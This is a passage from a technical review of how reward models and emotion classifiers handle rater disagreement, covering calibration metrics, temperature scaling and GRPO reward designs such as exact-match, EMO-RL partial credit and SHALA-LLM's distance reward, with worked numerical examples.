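The votes aren't enough to tell whether these are the right two groups, so an ensemble could match every vote share while learning groups that don't exist. Every pair in this example splits 50–50, but the same would happen if half of people ranked the replies C, A, B and the other half B, A, C, or if all six possible orders were equally common. In the original example nobody ranks the mixed reply C last, whereas with the orders C, A, B and B, A, C, half of people rank it first and the other half rank it last.

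The vote shares are already exact, so more votes on the same pairs wouldn't help. The missing information is which votes came from the same person. Rater identifiers would provide some of it if each rater judged several of the pairs, and asking people to rank all three replies would distinguish these cases directly.

A calibrated ensemble might also contain a member with extreme preferences, such as favouring dismissive replies. The researchers prove that removing members that disagree unusually often with the population does only limited damage to calibration. However, the guarantee is so loose that it excludes almost nothing when raters disagree as much as they do in HelpSteer2, where an average of 74% side with the majority. People should read samples of the replies each member scores highest before using the ensemble to train a chatbot.

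Developers also have to decide which member's chatbot answers a given user. One suggestion is to choose at random according to the weights. If 70% of users want A and 30% want B, random choice gives users the reply they want 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if everyone gets A. Random choice makes sense for creative writing, where variety is valuable in itself. For someone in distress, it would be better to learn which kind of support they want, or to offer both.

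### Choosing a design for emotion data

None of these experiments measured disagreement about emotions, and all but the role-play test used general preference data. The comparison below is therefore mostly about what each design could learn from suitable labels.

| Design | Labels it needs | Can it separate a split from a tie? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread, five answers | Several votes per pair, with ties and strengths | Yes | Finds splits only moderately well |
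| Five rating classes | Several people's ratings of each reply | Yes | Measures only extreme splits |
| Mean and spread, two thresholds | Comparisons and quality labels | Yes, if several people supply the quality labels | Assumes opinions have one peak |
| Nine scores | Comparisons, ideally with quality labels | In principle | Comparisons alone don't determine the distribution |
| Ensemble | Vote shares | No, because every member picks a winner | May learn groups that don't exist |

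The emotional preference datasets described earlier mostly lack the labels these designs need, because their developers collected one vote per pair or kept only unanimous or majority labels. A developer could train an ensemble on the original votes behind *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, but the other designs would require asking annotators additional questions.

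Developers could get human thresholds by asking people two extra questions about each reply, "Is this reply at least acceptable?" and "Is it good?" The answers would be noisy for any single reply. With thresholds of −1 and 1, if seven of ten people find a reply acceptable and three find it good, the estimated spread is 1.9. If one answer to each question changes, so that eight find it acceptable and two find it good, the estimate drops to 1.2. A reward model can average out much of this noise across similar replies, but a spread calculated from ten people's opinions of one reply is unreliable.

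The five-class design seems the best starting point for a new emotional-support dataset. It had the highest AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it doesn't assume that scores have a single peak, and it uses ordinary ratings, which people find easy to give. Developers could measure divisiveness by the variance of the predicted ratings instead of multiplying the share of 1s by the share of 5s, so that a split between 2 and 4 would also count. If raters only compare replies, the mean-variance model with all five answers is the better choice.

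The spread has a different meaning for descriptions of a clip. If listeners disagree about the description "the speaker is angry", some hear anger and others don't. Penalising the spread would teach a model to avoid naming a disputed emotion, even when the most accurate description is that the speaker sounds angry to some people and sad to others. A description should report that ambiguity, although a reply to a person in distress can reasonably be cautious.

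## Checking calibration when raters disagree

Developers need to check the finished model's probabilities against raters' votes, whichever design they choose. The usual measure, expected calibration error, can be near zero or very large for the same model, depending on which labels the developer uses to calculate it.

### Two versions of calibration error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the model's top answer. In each bin, the developer compares the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of top answers that match the labels. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

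ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose two reward models favour the same reply in each of 200 comparisons but differ in confidence. Each model's predictions fall into two bins of 100. The table shows how often the favoured reply matches the majority's choice and how often it matches a randomly drawn rater's vote.

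| Reward model | Bin | Average confidence | Matches the majority | Matches a random rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1 | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Overconfident | 2 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Accurate | 1 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Accurate | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |

The overconfident model has an ECE of 0 against majority labels and 20 percentage points (½ × 25 + ½ × 15) against the votes of randomly chosen raters. The accurate model has an ECE of 20 points against majority labels and 0 against random votes. A developer who checked only majority labels would therefore choose the overconfident model.

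Tao and colleagues call the two versions voted-label and true-label ECE. For true-label ECE, they draw one label per item from the rater distribution, compute the error, and average it over 100 draws. Small test sets inflate this error because the gaps are absolute values, so chance differences don't cancel out. With 100 comparisons per bin, the accurate model above would have an average error of 3 to 4 points instead of 0. Comparing the average confidence in each bin with the average vote share avoids the noise from drawing labels.

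One vote per comparison is enough to estimate true-label ECE, provided the raters were a random sample and nobody filtered the votes, but it can't establish whether the model is right about any particular comparison.

### The objection to calibration error

Baan and colleagues tested their objection to majority labels on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the language model RoBERTa with an "oracle" whose predictions were the vote shares. Against majority labels, the oracle's ECE was 0.25 and RoBERTa's was 0.14, so the perfect predictor looked worse calibrated. The oracle would do better on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI includes only items on which at most three of five earlier raters agreed.

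They propose three replacements, which are easiest to explain with the clip that five raters called angry, three called sad and two called neutral. Suppose a model gives these emotions probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

- The entropy error is the model's entropy minus the raters' entropy. Here it is 0.23 − 1.03 = −0.80, and the negative sign indicates overconfidence.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order as the raters. This clip counts as correct.
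- The distribution error is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.45.

The distribution error is the most informative of these. A model that predicted 0.2 angry, 0.3 sad and 0.5 neutral would have an entropy error of 0 despite ranking the emotions in reverse order.

Baan and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident and one below 1 makes it more confident, without changing its top answer. A temperature of 2 cut RoBERTa's ECE against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but scaling also lowered confidence on items where people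 agreed, so fewer items had almost no error.

To see how well a realistic model could do, Baan and colleagues used 20 of each item's 100 votes to predict the full set. Two such samples had almost identical error distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's error distribution was far from this human benchmark, with a divergence of 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The benchmark is slightly too strict because the 20 votes were included in the 100 being predicted, but that can't explain such a large gap.

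The distribution error needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, but this holds only if the vote shares are very precise. If 70% of people prefer reply A and five raters vote, the expected error is smallest for a model that predicts 80%. With a single rater, it is smallest at 100%.

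### Keeping the metric and changing the labels

Tao and colleagues accept the objection to majority labels but keep ECE because it measures the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing the model's confidence with one person's judgment. Drawing the labels from the rater distribution solves the oracle problem, since the oracle's error is then 0 apart from chance. They also report cross-entropy and the Brier score, which are proper scoring rules even with few votes.

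The scoring rules are needed because true-label ECE still pools items. Like the calibration within value groups described earlier, true-label ECE can be perfect even when the model is wrong about every pair. Baan and colleagues are therefore right that calibration has to be checked item by item. True-label ECE is best treated as a test of overall confidence.

Isotonic regression, one of the corrections that Tao and colleagues tested, adjusts only the probability of the top answer. On one image classifier it had the lowest true-label ECE of any method, 0.72 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for a correction that adjusts the probability of every answer. But its cross-entropy was worse, 0.340 against 0.271.

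### Why temperature scaling can increase overconfidence

Developers normally choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on a held-out set of majority labels. Tao and colleagues show how this fails with a toy example of three clusters of points. Everyone agrees on the label in the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% of people choose one label and 30% another. Every point in the middle cluster therefore gets the same majority label, so the labels used to train a small neural network contain no information about the disagreement.

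Temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) on voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised its ECE on true labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 makes a network more confident. Two other standard corrections also reduced the voted-label ECE but raised the true-label ECE to about 9.7%.

The error comes from fitting the temperature to majority labels. In the middle cluster, the loss on these labels keeps falling as the network's confidence approaches 100%, which pulls the temperature down. The loss on the actual votes would be lowest at 70% confidence. If a third of the points are in the middle cluster, full confidence there produces a 30-point error on those points, or 10% overall, which is close to the 9.64% observed.

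The same thing can happen to a reward model. Under Bradley–Terry, temperature scaling divides every margin by T, so a temperature of 3.5 reduces a margin of 2.94 to 0.84, and the predicted probability from 95% to 70%. But if the model scores the majority's choice higher on every held-out pair, lowering T reduces the loss −log σ(m/T) on every pair, so fitting T pushes all predictions towards 100%.

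Even a well-chosen temperature corrects only the predicted probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same constant, and GRPO cancels that constant when it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The temperature therefore has no effect on a chatbot trained with GRPO on those scores alone.

Tao and colleagues prove that majority labels lead to a lower temperature than vote shares do if the model is already more confident on disputed items than the raters' agreement justifies. They also show that the error grows with disagreement if the model's confidence doesn't depend on how much raters disagree. A model that was less confident on disputed items would do better. In their experiments, the error rose steadily with disagreement, and on ChaosNLI it was between 19 and 25 percentage points.

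### Corrections that use the votes

The simplest correction keeps temperature scaling but fits the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels. Another version fits it to one randomly drawn vote per item. Dirichlet-Soft, the most flexible correction, replaces the temperature with a full matrix of weights, so the score for one answer can affect the probability of another. For emotions, it could learn that a high score for anger often goes with some votes for sadness.

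Developers who have only majority labels can use another version, which measures the model's average confidence in those labels and smooths them by the difference between that average and 100%. If the average is 80% and there are four emotions, the remaining 20% is spread evenly across all four, so the majority emotion gets a target of 0.85 and the other three get 0.05 each.

The table shows true-label ECE, in percentage points, for one model on each of four benchmarks. The middle four columns all use temperature scaling and differ only in the labels used to fit it.

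| Benchmark | Majority labels | Smoothed majority labels | One random vote | Vote shares | Dirichlet-Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.29 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 10.55 | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 18.72 | 9.34 | 10.09 | 9.76 | 8.35 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 22.25 | 5.05 | 5.07 | 5.13 | 3.94 |

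Tao and colleagues tested two models per benchmark, eight in total. Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling across all eight models. The flexibility of its matrix wasn't the main reason, because the same matrix fitted to majority labels did worse than ordinary temperature scaling on seven of them.

For fitting a temperature, one random vote per item worked about as well as the full vote shares, with a difference of at most 0.4 points. This makes sense because a temperature is a single number and the randomness in thousands of votes averages out. The finding is encouraging for preference datasets, most of which have one vote per pair, but it applies only to fitting a temperature. To test the result, Tao and colleagues still used every vote, about 51 per image on CIFAR-10H and 100 per item on ChaosNLI.

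Smoothing majority labels is riskier because it assumes that a model's average uncertainty matches the average disagreement among raters, which isn't guaranteed for a model trained on emotion labels. It reduced the error by 77% on one model but by only 9% on another, where it gave a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 that fit the vote shares.

None of the four benchmarks concerns emotions or rewards. In the two skin-lesion benchmarks, Tao and colleagues simulated the disagreement. They generated labels from five or nine dermatologists per image using typical rates of confusion between diagnoses, so a textbook melanoma and a borderline one get the same expected split of labels. The general argument should also apply to emotional preferences, because it depends only on the labels, but the size of the improvement may differ.

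### Calibration tests for reward models

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2. Each item in this benchmark has a prompt and four replies, one of which is correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and computed ECE over all the replies. (The formula in their appendix leaves out the exponential that ordinary reward scores need, presumably a slip in the notation.)

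Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, though the two rankings didn't match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic replies, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in mathematics can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

A low ECE alone doesn't show that a reward model can identify the correct reply on this test. A model that gave all four replies the same score would predict 25% for each, and exactly one in four is correct, so its ECE would be 0.

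The results also provide no evidence about human disagreement. The label is the correct reply, not a person's vote, so the ideal model would give that reply a probability of 100%. If 70% of people prefer a sympathetic reply and 30% prefer advice, neither reply is correct in the benchmark's sense. Thies and colleagues excluded the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several replies are correct, because it didn't fit their method.

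*RewardUQ* tests a different uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. Each reward model outputs a score and an interval around it. The upper bound on the probability that people prefer response A to response B uses the highest plausible score for A and the lowest for B, and the lower bound does the reverse. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1.15, each give or take 0.3. The predicted probability that people prefer A is 70%, with bounds of 56% and 81%.

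The researchers compared four ways to compute these intervals, including groups of reward models trained from different starting points. They measured how far the observed frequency in each bin fell outside the average bound. For two representative models, this bound error was below 0.01 and ordinary ECE was below 0.1. No method was consistently best, and starting from an existing reward model made more difference than the choice of method.

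Very wide bounds would never be wrong, so the researchers also use a score that favours intervals that don't overlap when the model ranks the replies correctly. The score is sensible for detecting a lack of data, but it has little to do with disagreement. In the example, the intervals run from 1.7 to 2.3 and from 0.85 to 1.45, so they don't overlap and the model counts as confident that A is better, even though it predicts that three in ten people prefer B.

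RewardUQ's evaluation data, from the first version of RewardBench, also have only one preferred reply per pair. A single vote gives a share of either 0% or 100%, so it can't show whether bounds of 56% and 81% are right for that pair. With ten or more votes per pair, a developer could check directly how often the share of people who prefer A falls between the bounds, after allowing for noise in the votes.

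### Model uncertainty and disagreement on GoEmotions

The closest evidence on emotions comes from classifiers. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) asked whether models are less certain about texts that people disagree on. They used 23,990 comments from GoEmotions, with the labels reduced to nine emotions, and trained three language models on the majority labels. They then correlated the entropy of each model's probabilities with the entropy of the raters' votes.

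They tried three techniques that don't need individual votes. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions from one model, with different parts randomly switched off each time. The third is label smoothing. They also trained models on vote shares to see how much the extra information would help.

| Training method | Correlation with disagreement | KL divergence from the votes | Errors when flagging disputed comments |
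|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.084 | 5.30 | 45.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 1.12 | 42.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 2.80 | 40.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.218 | 3.27 | 40.9% |
| Vote shares | 0.375 | 1.49 | 37.6% |

An ordinary classifier's uncertainty was almost unrelated to disagreement. Vote shares helped most, but the resulting correlation of 0.375 still leaves most of the variation in disagreement unexplained. The results in the last column are weaker than they look because about 54% of the comments counted as disputed. Flagging every comment would therefore be wrong 46% of the time, barely worse than the ordinary classifier.

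Label smoothing came closest to the votes in KL divergence but was the weakest of the three techniques at identifying disputed comments, because it lowers confidence on clear and disputed comments alike. Temperature scaling has the same limitation. In a reward model, it divides every margin by the same number, which leaves the order of the margins unchanged, so it can't improve the detection of split votes.

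The distance measures also ranked the methods differently. Training on vote shares gave the lowest squared error (0.0125, compared with 0.0443 for the ensemble) but the highest Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.382, compared with 0.285). Alies and colleagues suggest that the number of emotions may explain this. The result is still strange, since these models were trained on the votes themselves, and it is a good reason to report more than one measure.

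The low correlations are partly due to the data. Each comment had an average of 2.8 raters. If 70% of people would choose one emotion for a comment and 30% another, three raters would all agree 37% of the time, so many disputed comments look clear. GoEmotions raters could also choose several emotions, so some of the measured disagreement may come from individual raters who noticed a mixture. The study shows that standard uncertainty estimates are poor at finding disputed comments, but it had too few raters per comment to measure how poor they are.

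### A procedure for checking a reward model

No published test does all of this for emotional preferences, but a developer could combine the methods above as follows.

1. Set aside a random sample of comparisons before any filtering by agreement, and collect at least ten votes on each from raters who represent the intended users.
2. If the model needs a temperature, fit it on other comparisons, using individual votes. One per comparison is enough.
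3. Report accuracy against the majority, the Brier score and the distance to the vote shares, separately for comparisons with high, medium and low agreement.
4. Test whether small margins identify split votes, using the AUROC, for which the best reward model described earlier reached only about 0.65.
5. State the number of raters per comparison next to every result, and release the individual votes.

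If the form allows ties, the developer should keep ties separate from split votes at every step, since a model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Sorting comparisons by agreement biases the calibration check if the same votes are used to score the model. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every comparison. With ten raters, about 3% of the comparisons get a 10–0 vote by chance, and a model that correctly predicts 70% looks 30 points underconfident on them. On the comparisons that happen to split 5–5, it looks 20 points overconfident. Using half the raters to sort the comparisons and the other half to score the model removes this bias.

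Even a perfect model gets a worse Brier score when there are few votes, as in the earlier example with three emotions. If a model predicts a share q for A and a share s of n raters choose A, the squared error (q − s)² is too high by p(1 − p)/n on average, where p is the true share. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) corrects for this. For a prediction of 95% and a 7-to-3 vote, the squared error is 0.063 and the corrected value is 0.039. The correction is unreliable for a single comparison and can be larger than the squared error, giving a negative result, but it works on average across many comparisons. Without it, a developer who adds raters could mistake the resulting drop in error for an improvement in the model.

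A human baseline makes the remaining error easier to interpret. The developer can use one group of raters to predict the votes of another, as Baan and colleagues did. If ten people's votes predict those of the next ten much better than the reward model does, the model is missing something about how people respond to the replies. The baseline applies only to the population the raters came from, and an average over everyone can hide groups who consistently want different kinds of support.

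## Rewarding a model directly from emotion labels

Developers who compute the reward with a fixed formula have no reward model to calibrate, but the formula can still make the trained model overconfident. Most of these formulas reward a model for naming one emotion, and a few reward it for predicting how raters' labels would split across emotions.

### Exact-match rewards

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model, *EmotionThinker*, to explain what it hears and then name the emotion. The answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored label and 0 otherwise, the same rule that Zhao and colleagues used for video. The model can get another 0.3 for following the required format and up to 0.5 for its explanation.

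For the clip that five raters called angry, three sad and two neutral, the stored label is "angry". If the model answers "angry" with probability q, its expected reward is q, so the best policy is to answer "angry" every time.

Keeping all ten votes wouldn't solve this. Suppose the developer draws one vote at random each time the clip comes up and rewards a match. A model that always answers "angry" earns 0.5 on average, while one that answers in proportion to the votes earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. With cross-entropy, training on single votes leads to the same best prediction as training on vote shares, because the loss grows very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that a rater chose. The exact-match reward has no such penalty. Its expected value is an average of the vote shares, weighted by the model's probability of giving each answer, so it is highest when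 the model always gives the most common answer.

GRPO moves the model toward a single label gradually. Suppose the model samples eight answers for a clip, as in EmotionThinker, and four are "angry", the rewarded label. The match rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each "angry" answer gets an advantage of +1 and every other answer gets −1. Training makes "angry" more likely until all eight samples agree. The match rewards are then equal and no longer affect training on this clip.

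Wang and colleagues also penalise the model's KL divergence from its starting point, with a coefficient of 0.04. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/0.04), or about 70 billion. Training stops long before the odds rise that far, but a penalty this small does almost nothing to preserve disagreement.

The reward for explanations doesn't help either. A second model grades each explanation, partly on whether it fits the audio. If explanations for answers that differ from the stored label score higher on average than explanations for answers that match it, Wang and colleagues reduce the explanation reward for the whole group. For example, if the stored label is "angry" and explanations for "sad" average 0.8 while those for "angry" average 0.6, they multiply the explanation reward by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. A convincing case for sadness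 can therefore reduce the weight given to the grader's scores, even though three in ten raters would agree with it.

Rewarding exact matches improves accuracy. Average accuracy across four speech tests rose from 52.6% before reinforcement learning to 62.9% with the match and format rewards, and to 68.9% with the full method. Supervised training on the same data reached only 53.9%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the model's answers with vote shares, so the results don't show how overconfident it became.

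### Credit for related emotions

A softer reward gives partial credit for a near miss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-RL*, based theirs on Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that arranges eight basic emotions in a circle with similar ones side by side. If θ is the angle between two emotions, their similarity is

½ (cos θ + 1).

An answer that exactly matches the stored label earns a reward of 1. Any other answer earns α times its similarity to the stored label if that similarity is above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier α falls from 1 to 0 during training. "Neutral" has a fixed similarity of 0.5 to every emotion, so confusing it with an emotion earns 0.

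Neighbouring emotions on the wheel are 45° apart and have a similarity of 0.85. Those two places apart have a similarity of 0.5, so only neighbours earn partial credit. The table shows the rewards for the clip.

| Answer | Raters who chose it | Reward at the start of training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sad | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disgusted | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

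The reward gives credit for disgust, which no rater heard, and none for sadness or neutrality. It reflects how similar the categories are, which is the same for every clip, and doesn't capture how raters disagreed on this clip. By the end of training, it is an ordinary exact-match reward.

Combining similarity with the individual votes could make things worse. Disgust is next to both anger and sadness on the wheel. If the developer averaged the initial rewards over all ten votes, "angry" would earn 0.5, but "disgusted", which no rater chose, would earn the highest reward, at 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68.

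Partial credit seems to help a model learn the stored labels. On MELD, a collection of clips from the television series *Friends*, about 60% of the exact-match rewards were 0, which gave the model little to learn from. Accuracy rose from 55.4% with exact matching to 63.9% with partial credit, and to 69.6% when the model also had to reason in a fixed sequence of steps. Li and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run, so the figures may be somewhat high.

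Li and colleagues' results on IEMOCAP are harder to explain. Its four categories are anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. No two are neighbours on the standard wheel, so partial credit would never apply, yet accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.9%. If they trained on IEMOCAP for this test, which the paper doesn't make clear, the improvement must have another cause.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model list any emotion words. Its reward formula merges different forms of a word, then synonyms, and then related emotions according to an emotion wheel. It compares the resulting set with the stored set using F1, which balances the share of predicted emotions that are correct against the share of stored emotions that the model predicted. The reward is the average F1 score over five emotion wheels.

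A set of labels can record that more than one emotion applies. If the stored set is "angry" and "sad", and the emotion wheels don't group them together, naming both earns 1 and naming only "angry" earns 0.67. But the set doesn't record how many raters heard each emotion, so the reward can't reflect this. The set would be the same if five raters heard anger and three heard sadness, if those numbers were reversed, or if every rater heard both.

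The model also learned to produce long lists, because under this formula synonyms merge without lowering the reward and each extra word gives the model another chance to match. Lian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a length penalty. If the stored set has three words and the model lists six, their strictest penalty multiplies the reward by 0.25, the middle one by 0.5 and the loosest by 0.61. The loosest penalty, which is the ratio of the logarithms of the two lengths, is flawed for clips with one stored word. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so adding a second word reduces the reward to 0.

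Without a penalty, the model scored 68.4 on a test of open-ended emotion recognition, compared with 62.8 after supervised training on the same data. All three penalties shortened the lists and lowered the score by less than a point. The test uses the same wheel-based formula as the reward, so the higher score shows that the model learned to maximise the formula, but not that its lists match what different listeners hear.

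### Rewarding stated probabilities

The reward that Wu and colleagues use in *SHALA-LLM*, where the model writes out its probabilities, is

H × (1 − D),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the stated probabilities and the vote shares. The weight H is the entropy of the votes divided by its maximum, so it is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split across all the answers. With the eight emotions used for MSP-Podcast, the 5–3–2 clip has a weight of about 0.5.

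They compare this with a majority reward, which is the probability the model gives the most common label. The table leaves out the weight and shows the reward different predictions would get on the clip.

| Stated probabilities (angry, sad, neutral) | Majority reward | 1 − D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

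The majority reward favours certainty, as exact matching does, while the distance reward is highest for the raters' own split.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text and audio, on ChaosNLI, MSP-Podcast and GoEmotions. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per pair of sentences and is not an emotion dataset. They used both speech and text from MSP-Podcast, and merged the GoEmotions labels into six emotions plus neutral. The table shows the distance from the vote shares (lower is better), with macro-F1 against the majority label in brackets (higher is better).

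| Training | ChaosNLI | MSP-Podcast | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 (0.473) | 0.640 (0.266) | 0.681 (0.345) |
| Majority reward | 0.477 (0.650) | 0.580 (0.233) | 0.542 (0.591) |
| Distance reward, unweighted | 0.192 (0.686) | 0.550 (0.276) | 0.449 (0.544) |
| Distance reward, weighted | 0.181 (0.758) | 0.544 (0.301) | 0.465 (0.589) |

On ChaosNLI, the majority reward improved F1 but moved the model's probabilities further from the raters' votes. The harm was greatest on the items people disagreed about most, where the overlap between the probabilities and the votes (1 is a perfect match) was 0.84 without training and 0.69 with the majority reward. The weighted distance reward cut the distance from 0.477 to 0.181, a large improvement over the majority reward.

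The results for emotions are much weaker. On MSP-Podcast, the distance fell only from 0.580 to 0.544. For comparison, a model that was certain of "angry" on the 5–3–2 clip would have a distance of 0.56. Here training with the majority reward also brought the model closer to the votes, presumably because the untrained model recognised emotions so poorly that learning the most common label helped.

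Two choices in the MSP-Podcast test may have affected these numbers. Wu and colleagues dropped every clip for which a rater gave an answer outside the eight emotions, which left 12,955 clips and probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones. They also divided the clips into equal parts instead of using the standard split by speaker, so the model may have heard some of the test speakers during training. That should have made the test easier, which makes the small improvement more disappointing.

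The prompt may have limited the model's performance because it doesn't match the reward. In the prompts for both emotion datasets, each probability is supposed to reflect the presence and strength of an emotion, but the reward compares it with the share of raters who chose that emotion. If every rater hears strong anger and faint sadness, a model following the prompt might answer 0.8 and 0.2, even though all the raters may have chosen anger. A prompt for the share of listeners who would choose each emotion would match the reward.

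The distance reward also needs several votes per clip. With one random vote per clip and no weight, a model that always predicts 100% "angry" would earn 0.50 on average, while a model that predicts the true shares would earn 0.35, so the reward would again favour certainty. A reward based on the Brier score would favour the accurate model, with an average penalty of 0.62 compared with 1.00 for the certain one. Most emotion datasets have only a few votes per item, so a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would be a safer reward.

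A smaller distance from the raters' votes doesn't guarantee a sensible prediction on each item. Wu and colleagues give an example from ChaosNLI on which 45% of raters chose entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model assigned 100% to contradiction. The trained model assigned 20% to entailment, 50% to neutral and 30% to contradiction. That is about half as far from the votes, but it gives the highest probability to neutral, which the fewest raters chose.

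### Why the weight nearly cancels

Wu and colleagues intended the weight H to make disputed items count for more in training. Under GRPO it almost certainly doesn't. The advantage of sample i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where r_i is the sample's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight depends on the votes and not on the model's answer, so every sample for a clip has the same weight. If s_i is the unweighted reward 1 − D, then r_i = H s_i and

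A_i = H (s_i − mean of s) / (H × standard deviation of s + ε).

Unless H or the spread of the rewards is extremely small, ε makes no difference and H cancels.

Suppose four predictions for the clip have unweighted rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.158, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With a weight of 0.5, the rewards become 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The average and standard deviation also halve, so the advantages stay the same. A clip with a 4–1 vote therefore has as much influence as one with a 2–1–1–1 vote, other things being equal.

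Unanimous items are the exception because their weight is 0, so every prediction gets a reward of 0 and every advantage is 0. Wu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, so the model learns nothing from these items. They make up 2,963 of the 12,955 clips from MSP-Podcast (23%) and 1,434 of the 6,567 comments from GoEmotions (22%). In effect, the weight removes unanimous items and treats the rest almost equally.

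This argument depends on whether the experiments divided by the standard deviation. The formula in the main text and the full version in the appendix both include the division. Wu and colleagues trained with TRL, an open-source library, and say that they kept its default settings unless they specified otherwise. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library includes the division unless developers turn it off with a setting called scale_rewards. The paper doesn't mention changing that setting. The code wasn't public when the paper appeared, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

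The results fit this explanation. ChaosNLI can have few unanimous items because each has 100 votes, so the weighted and unweighted methods should be nearly identical there. The weighted version scored higher (76.8% accuracy against 73.6%), but Wu and colleagues ran each version only once, and a 3.2-point gap on a test set of about 620 items could easily be due to chance. On GoEmotions, where the weight removes over a fifth of the data, the weighted version was further from the raters (0.465 against 0.449). The improvement over the majority reward comes mainly from comparing predictions with vote shares, not from the weight.

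A developer who wants disputed clips to count for more could multiply the advantages by the weight after the division, or show the model those clips more often. Turning off the division would also work, but the size of each update would then depend on the raw scale of the rewards, as Hugging Face warns. In each case, the weight should stay above 0 for unanimous clips, because the model learns from them when to be confident, and a model that sees only disputed clips could learn to spread its probabilities across several emotions for every clip.

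The same cancellation affects EMO-RL's fading partial credit. Suppose the stored label is "angry" and the model samples six answers, two "disgusted" and four "happy". If all six follow the required format, the "disgusted" answers each have an advantage of 1.41 whether α is 1 or 0.05. Partial credit fades as intended only when at least one sample matches the stored label; otherwise, it keeps its full effect until α reaches exactly 0.

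### Audio-language models trained on vote shares

*Disentangling Reasoning in Large Audio-Language Models for Ambiguous Emotion Prediction* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with other ways to train on the same vote shares. The experiments used Qwen2-Audio, which takes speech and text, on the IEMOCAP and CREMA-D datasets. CREMA-D has six emotions and 4 to 12 raters per clip.

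They read the probabilities from the scores the model gives to the emotion names as its next word, instead of asking the model to write them out. They also gave GPT-4o the vote shares for each training clip and asked it to write an explanation that points out cues for both the majority and the minority label.

They trained the model in four ways:

- Supervised training combines a loss for imitating GPT-4o's explanations with the KL divergence from the vote shares.
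- DPO adds a preference for GPT-4o's explanation over the model's own explanations when these lead to probabilities far from the votes.
- GRPO uses the negative KL divergence as the reward, plus a small reward for the format.
- GRPO with a reference adds GPT-4o's explanation to each group of samples.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the vote shares, where lower is better. It is the square of the distance used in SHALA-LLM if both use the same logarithm, so the values aren't directly comparable with those in SHALA-LLM.

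| Training | IEMOCAP | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Supervised | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GRPO with a reference | 0.20 | 0.20 |

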